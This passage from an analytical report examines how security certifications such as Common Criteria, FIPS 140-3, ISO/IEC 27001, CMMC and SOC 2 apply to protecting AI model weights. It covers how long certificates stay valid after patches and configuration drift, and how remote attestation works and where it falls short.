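Part of the difficulty is finding out who has been audited. One researcher had to assemble data on SOC 2 and related audits by hand because the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not collect the reports, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*. A study that relied only on companies' websites could also count a theft from a department the auditors never examined as a failure of the certificate.

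### What would make a comparison fair

None of these studies compares product certification with organization certification. Comparing their results would not work either, because many product flaws never lead to a breach at a company, and many breaches do not involve a product flaw.

A researcher comparing breaches at certified and uncertified companies would have to account for differences that the certificate did not cause. A company that cares about security is more likely to apply for a certificate, and it would probably suffer fewer breaches even without one. Some companies apply because they have just had a breach, which makes the certificate look harmful. A researcher could avoid some of these problems by comparing companies that were suddenly required to become certified, by a law or a large customer, with similar companies just outside the requirement.

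Differences in detection are harder to correct for. Certified products attract academics, who prefer to break well-known smartcards and can work from the certification documents. Companies with good monitoring also discover breaches that others miss. If certification leads a company to improve its monitoring, its recorded breaches may rise even as its actual breaches fall. This could badly distort comparisons of model weight theft, because a spy can copy a file and leave everything in place, so the theft may never be recorded.

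Insurance records could partly show whether certified organizations have fewer breaches. An insurer could compare claims from similar clients with and without a certificate such as Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme for basic security measures. Claims involve real losses, and the insurer knows how many clients made none. But claims leave out thefts that clients didn't notice, and certified clients may claim more or less often if the insurer gives them different terms.

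CMMC also makes it possible to compare a defense contractor's score of its own security with an outside assessor's score of the same systems. The difference shows how far a self-assessment can be trusted. Because both scores describe the same contractor, differences between careful and careless companies don't distort the comparison. The two assessments would have to cover the same scope and happen close together, since the contractor could improve its systems in between. Agreement between the scores would not show that the requirements prevent data theft, because a contractor could score itself honestly and still have its data stolen.

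Dishonest evidence would weaken any of these comparisons. Janovsky and colleagues warn that laboratories have a reason to pass products that should fail, because vendors pay them, and auditors have the same conflict of interest. If some certified companies never met the standard, the certified group will look less secure, and a researcher might blame the standard when the audit was at fault. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to recheck some of the certified companies, using assessors whom those companies did not choose or pay.

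Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, too few for breach statistics to settle which kind of certificate protects weights better, even if every theft became public. Suppose that 2 percent of uncertified companies suffer a serious breach each year, and that certification halves the risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would have to follow about 2,300 certified companies and as many uncertified ones for a year.

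Experiments are more promising. Several developers could each put a harmless, model-sized file in every kind of place where they keep weights. Independent testers could then try to steal it, with the same budget and time at each company and without knowing which parts of the company had which certificates. Researchers could trace each successful route and check whether it went through a certified product, a part of the organization that auditors had covered, or a machine that no certificate covered. A few dozen attempts would not give precise breach rates, but they would show which certificates had covered the routes that worked.

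## How long a certificate stays accurate as systems change

The results of even a well-designed theft experiment would apply only to the developers as they were during the test. Most security certificates last three to five years, but within a few months an AI developer may release a new model, rewrite part of its serving software and open another data center. A buyer needs to know which of these changes end a certificate and which an assessor will review only later, if at all.

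### Periods of validity

Common Criteria certificates once had no end date. Since June 2019, those that countries recognize under their international agreement have had a default life of five years. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) procedure *Certificate validity* (2021) describes this period as an administrative compromise between the needs of certifiers and businesses. It states that a certificate is technically valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict what attackers will learn afterwards. A certificate also applies only to the product versions in the Security Target, so an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 is not covered, as CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains.

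FIPS certificates normally last five years too. NIST also offers a two-year interim validation, which has helped it work through its queue of applications. A certificate can end early because the standard has changed. *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2022), a newsletter from the testing company atsec, quotes a rule that would move every module validated under the older FIPS 140-2 to a historical list after 21 September 2026, even if nobody had altered the module or found a flaw in it. Existing systems may keep using these modules.

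CMMC status at Levels 2 and 3 lasts three years, like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but without that scheme's yearly surveillance audits. Instead, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a senior official of the contractor to affirm every year that all systems in scope still meet the requirements. If government assessors investigate and find that they don't, their result overrides the earlier status.

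OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the previous one covered January to June 2025, so there is no gap between them. But a customer who reads the latest report in December 2026 learns nothing from it about the five months since June.

### A patch to the inference server

Suppose version 3.0 of a developer's inference server has a Common Criteria certificate, and a researcher finds a way to make the server reveal parts of its memory. The developer's engineers write a fix, call the result version 3.0.1, and want it on all 200 public replicas by the next evening.

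CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out the international rules for changed products. The developer writes an impact analysis that describes the change, lists the design documents, tests and manuals it affects, and argues how significant it is. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. For a minor change, the developer's own tests are enough, and the body adds the new version to the certificate's public listing, a process called maintenance. For a major change, a laboratory must re-evaluate the product, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. The rules have since been revised, but the Swedish certification body's procedure, CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), keeps the same two routes.

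A bug fix can be minor or major under the international rules, because a few changed lines may affect security more than a large rewrite. The EU is stricter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. While the laboratory re-evaluates the server, the certificate covers the version with the known vulnerability and not the repaired one. A customer whose contract requires a certified version would have to choose between complying with the contract and installing the fix.

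The EU scheme lets a developer have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, according to the scheme's text on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex (2025). The developer may then install a fix for a critical vulnerability at once if it sends the fix to the laboratory within five working days. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, which extends the Common Criteria to cover patches, has evaluators examine the original product and the maker's processes, but not the final patched product. A customer using the patched version, 3.0.1, would therefore be relying on the kind of evidence an organization audit provides.

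Patching code outside the cryptographic module, such as the code that handles requests, doesn't affect a FIPS certificate, because the certificate never covered that code. Patching a flaw in the encryption library would lead to revalidation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) lists separate revalidation routes for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, changes with no bearing on security, and new operating environments, among others. Under the FIPS 140-2 vulnerability route, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, the laboratory repeated the relevant tests, NIST waived its fee and reviewed the result quickly, and the certificate kept its old expiry date. If more than 30 percent of the module's security-relevant content had changed, the vendor needed the equivalent of a new validation.

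The patch would not affect a company's ISO/IEC 27001 certification, CMMC status or SOC 2 report. Auditors for these schemes want companies to fix flaws quickly. At the next yearly visit, an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor might pick the patch from the change records and check that somebody tested and approved it. A SOC 2 auditor might include it in a sample of 25 changes from several hundred. The CMMC official's next affirmation would cover the patched servers along with everything else. None of them would normally test whether the fix works.

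They could also miss a server that never received it. If the installation failed on 3 of the 200 replicas, an auditor who inspected 10 at random would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding any of them, and the visit might be months away. CMMC Level 3 should do better, because it requires contractors to use automated tools to detect misconfigured components and then remove or quarantine them.

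### Precise findings and durable ones

If a laboratory finds that nobody can read the weights through version 3.0's interface, a later change to the code can make that finding false. An auditor's finding that the developer tests its patches before installing them can remain true through 50 patches, even if one of them introduces a new vulnerability that the tests miss.

The same trade-off exists within the Common Criteria, where a change is less likely to require re-evaluation if the laboratory examined less of the product. At EAL 1, the lowest level, CCDB gives a change to the source code as an example of a minor change, because it does not affect the evidence the developer submitted. At a higher level, where the evaluators have studied the code, the same change could require re-evaluation.

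A certificate for one exact version goes out of date quickly when the developer changes its software constantly. If the developer releases a new server version every two weeks and a re-evaluation takes three months, it will release about six more versions before the certificate arrives. Maintenance helps only while the changes are minor. If one release in ten brings a major change, the developer can expect to need another re-evaluation about every 20 weeks.

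A better approach is to certify less of the server. The developer could put the functions that release keys and limit output in a small component that seldom changes, and leave the rest of the serving software outside the Target of Evaluation (TOE). This design fits RAND's advice to minimize the code that touches the weights. Under the EU's patching rules, a patch outside the TOE does not alter the certificate, though the developer has to report it. The laboratory must first verify that such changes can't affect the security of the TOE. This separation would be hard if the uncertified code also handled readable weights.

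Other kinds of change affect the schemes differently:

| Scheme | New model on the same servers | Same servers in a new data center |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | No effect, unless the weights are part of the TOE | No effect, if the Security Target's assumptions hold in the new building |
| FIPS 140-3 | No effect | No effect, if the module and its configuration are the same |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Covered by the developer's own risk assessment; auditors may look later | The developer should tell the certifier, which may visit and change the list of sites |
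| CMMC's rules, applied to weights | The new weights are in scope wherever they go | Probably a new assessment, because the boundary has changed |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Part of the next report, if the service is in scope | Part of the next report, if the service is in scope |

Moving to another building has little effect on a product certificate, because the laboratory assumed a guarded building and never checked one. The move matters much more under organizational and asset-based schemes. When the Department of Defense issued the CMMC rule, it explained that a significant change in architecture or boundary calls for a new assessment, while adding machines inside the existing boundary does not. So a developer that added 50 replicas to an assessed data center would only have to cover them in its yearly affirmation, but one that opened a new site could not rely on the affirmation alone.

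Certificates can also go out of date when the product stays the same but attackers learn new methods. Maintenance takes no account of new attacks, which is one reason it generally stops two years after certification. To check whether an unchanged product still resists attack, the developer can request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis with current methods. If the product passes, its certificate is extended. Under the 2021 international rules, a product that fails can keep its certificate if the developer publishes the result, including the lower grade of attack the product now resists. Otherwise, the certificate is archived. Under the EU rules, the certification body should withdraw a failed product's certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

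An organization certificate is easier to keep than a product certificate for a developer that changes something every few weeks. This helps the developer more than its customers, who want to know about the servers running now and need someone to watch for changes between assessments.

### Configuration drift

Brundage and colleagues use "configuration drift" for changes to a system's settings that make an audit result outdated or incomplete, even though the model itself may be the same. Their examples include a relaxed filter, a new tool for the model, and new rules for routing requests between models. For weight security, the equivalent might be an engineer who turns on a debugging function to investigate a slow server and forgets to turn it off. The server's version number would still be 3.0.1. An audit result can also be inaccurate from the first day if the auditors examine a test copy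 whose settings never matched the live system's.

Under one proposal, every certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. It would also define which changes are material. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. In a scheme for model weights, for example, the finding that no single operator can export the weights might hold only while every server runs an approved version, the output limit stays at or below the tested value, and the key manager requires two approvals for any change to its settings. Software could check all of these conditions every few minutes.

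Things that change slowly need less frequent review. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. They reserve continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. At AAL-2, the second of their assurance levels, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers are using, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two. That comparison would reveal a swapped model, but it would miss a debugging function switched on at the server, because the model's answers would stay the same.

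It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet for AI. If the conditions for review are too strict, a developer that updates its servers every two weeks will have a certificate that is usually under review, and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. The developer will press for loose conditions, but if they are too loose, drift will go unnoticed. Monitoring tools also need access to sensitive machines, so an attacker who takes over the tools may get closer to the weights or turn off the alerts.

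### Remote attestation, step by step

A monitoring tool usually relies on what a server reports about itself, and an intruder who controls the server can make it report anything. Remote attestation moves the report into hardware that the server's ordinary software can't alter. For the inference server, it could work like this:

1. The laboratory evaluates version 3.0.1 and computes a hash of each program and settings file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The certifier gives the approved fingerprints to the key manager.
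2. When a server starts, its hardware computes the hash of the first program before running it. That program does the same for the next one, and so on up to the inference software.
3. A security chip combines these fingerprints into a running record, by the rule *new record = hash(old record, new fingerprint)*. Software can add to the record but can't erase or rewrite it until the machine restarts.
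4. The key manager sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number and the record with a private key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't replay an old answer.
5. The key manager checks the signature, confirms that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key, and compares the record with the approved one. If they match, it releases the key to the weights. If they don't, it withholds the key and raises an alarm.

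The 3 replicas that missed the patch would fail the last step when they next started, if somebody had removed version 3.0 from the approved list. A forgotten debugging setting would also show up, but only if it was in a file the server had fingerprinted.

If the developer can add entries to the approved list, attestation shows only that the servers run software the developer has chosen. If only the certifier can add them, an urgent patch has to wait, because the key manager cannot distinguish a patched server from a tampered one. One possible compromise, modelled on the EU's patching rules, would let the developer add the new fingerprint immediately, marked as awaiting re-evaluation. The entry would lapse if the laboratory rejected the patch or did not receive it within five working days. Customers could then see how many servers were running fully evaluated software on any day.

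A related check could take place before installation. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines signed claims about a model or piece of software, such as where it came from and which scans it passed. The signature ties each claim to the exact bytes of the file, so nobody can reuse it for another file. The gate allows, blocks or quarantines the file based on these claims, which could include a laboratory's result. The paper describes a design and a plan for testing it, so we don't yet know how often such a gate would delay legitimate updates.

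CMMC Level 3 already requires contractors to verify critical software with cryptographic signatures or a root of trust, meaning hardware or code that other checks depend on. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for AAL-4, where it must cover a developer's whole infrastructure. Attesting one type of server is a much smaller task, and Google's on-premises version of Gemini already depends on something similar.

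### Thefts that attestation would miss

The record in step 3 describes the software as it was at startup. If an attacker later exploits a flaw and changes a program in memory, the record stays the same, so repeating the check every hour would not reveal the change. Restarting the servers regularly would at least force the attacker to break in again. The signed answer also doesn't show that the machine is in the building the assessors visited, only that a genuine chip started the approved software.

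People can steal weights without altering any software. Two administrators could conspire to approve an export that the certified key manager is designed to allow, and every server would still match its record. An organization audit, with its background checks and access reviews, might prevent this.

Copies outside the system never have to attest to the key manager, so all 224 running replicas in the earlier example could pass attestation while a decrypted checkpoint sat on a researcher's laptop.

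Attestation confirms that a server matches the one the laboratory evaluated, so a server with a flaw the laboratory missed will still pass. A device with Infineon's flawed library would have matched its approved fingerprint. Tan and colleagues similarly note that a signature can prove where a model came from but can't rule out a hidden backdoor. When someone does discover such a flaw, the developer can use the list of fingerprints to find which servers run the affected version and withhold the keys from them the next time they start.
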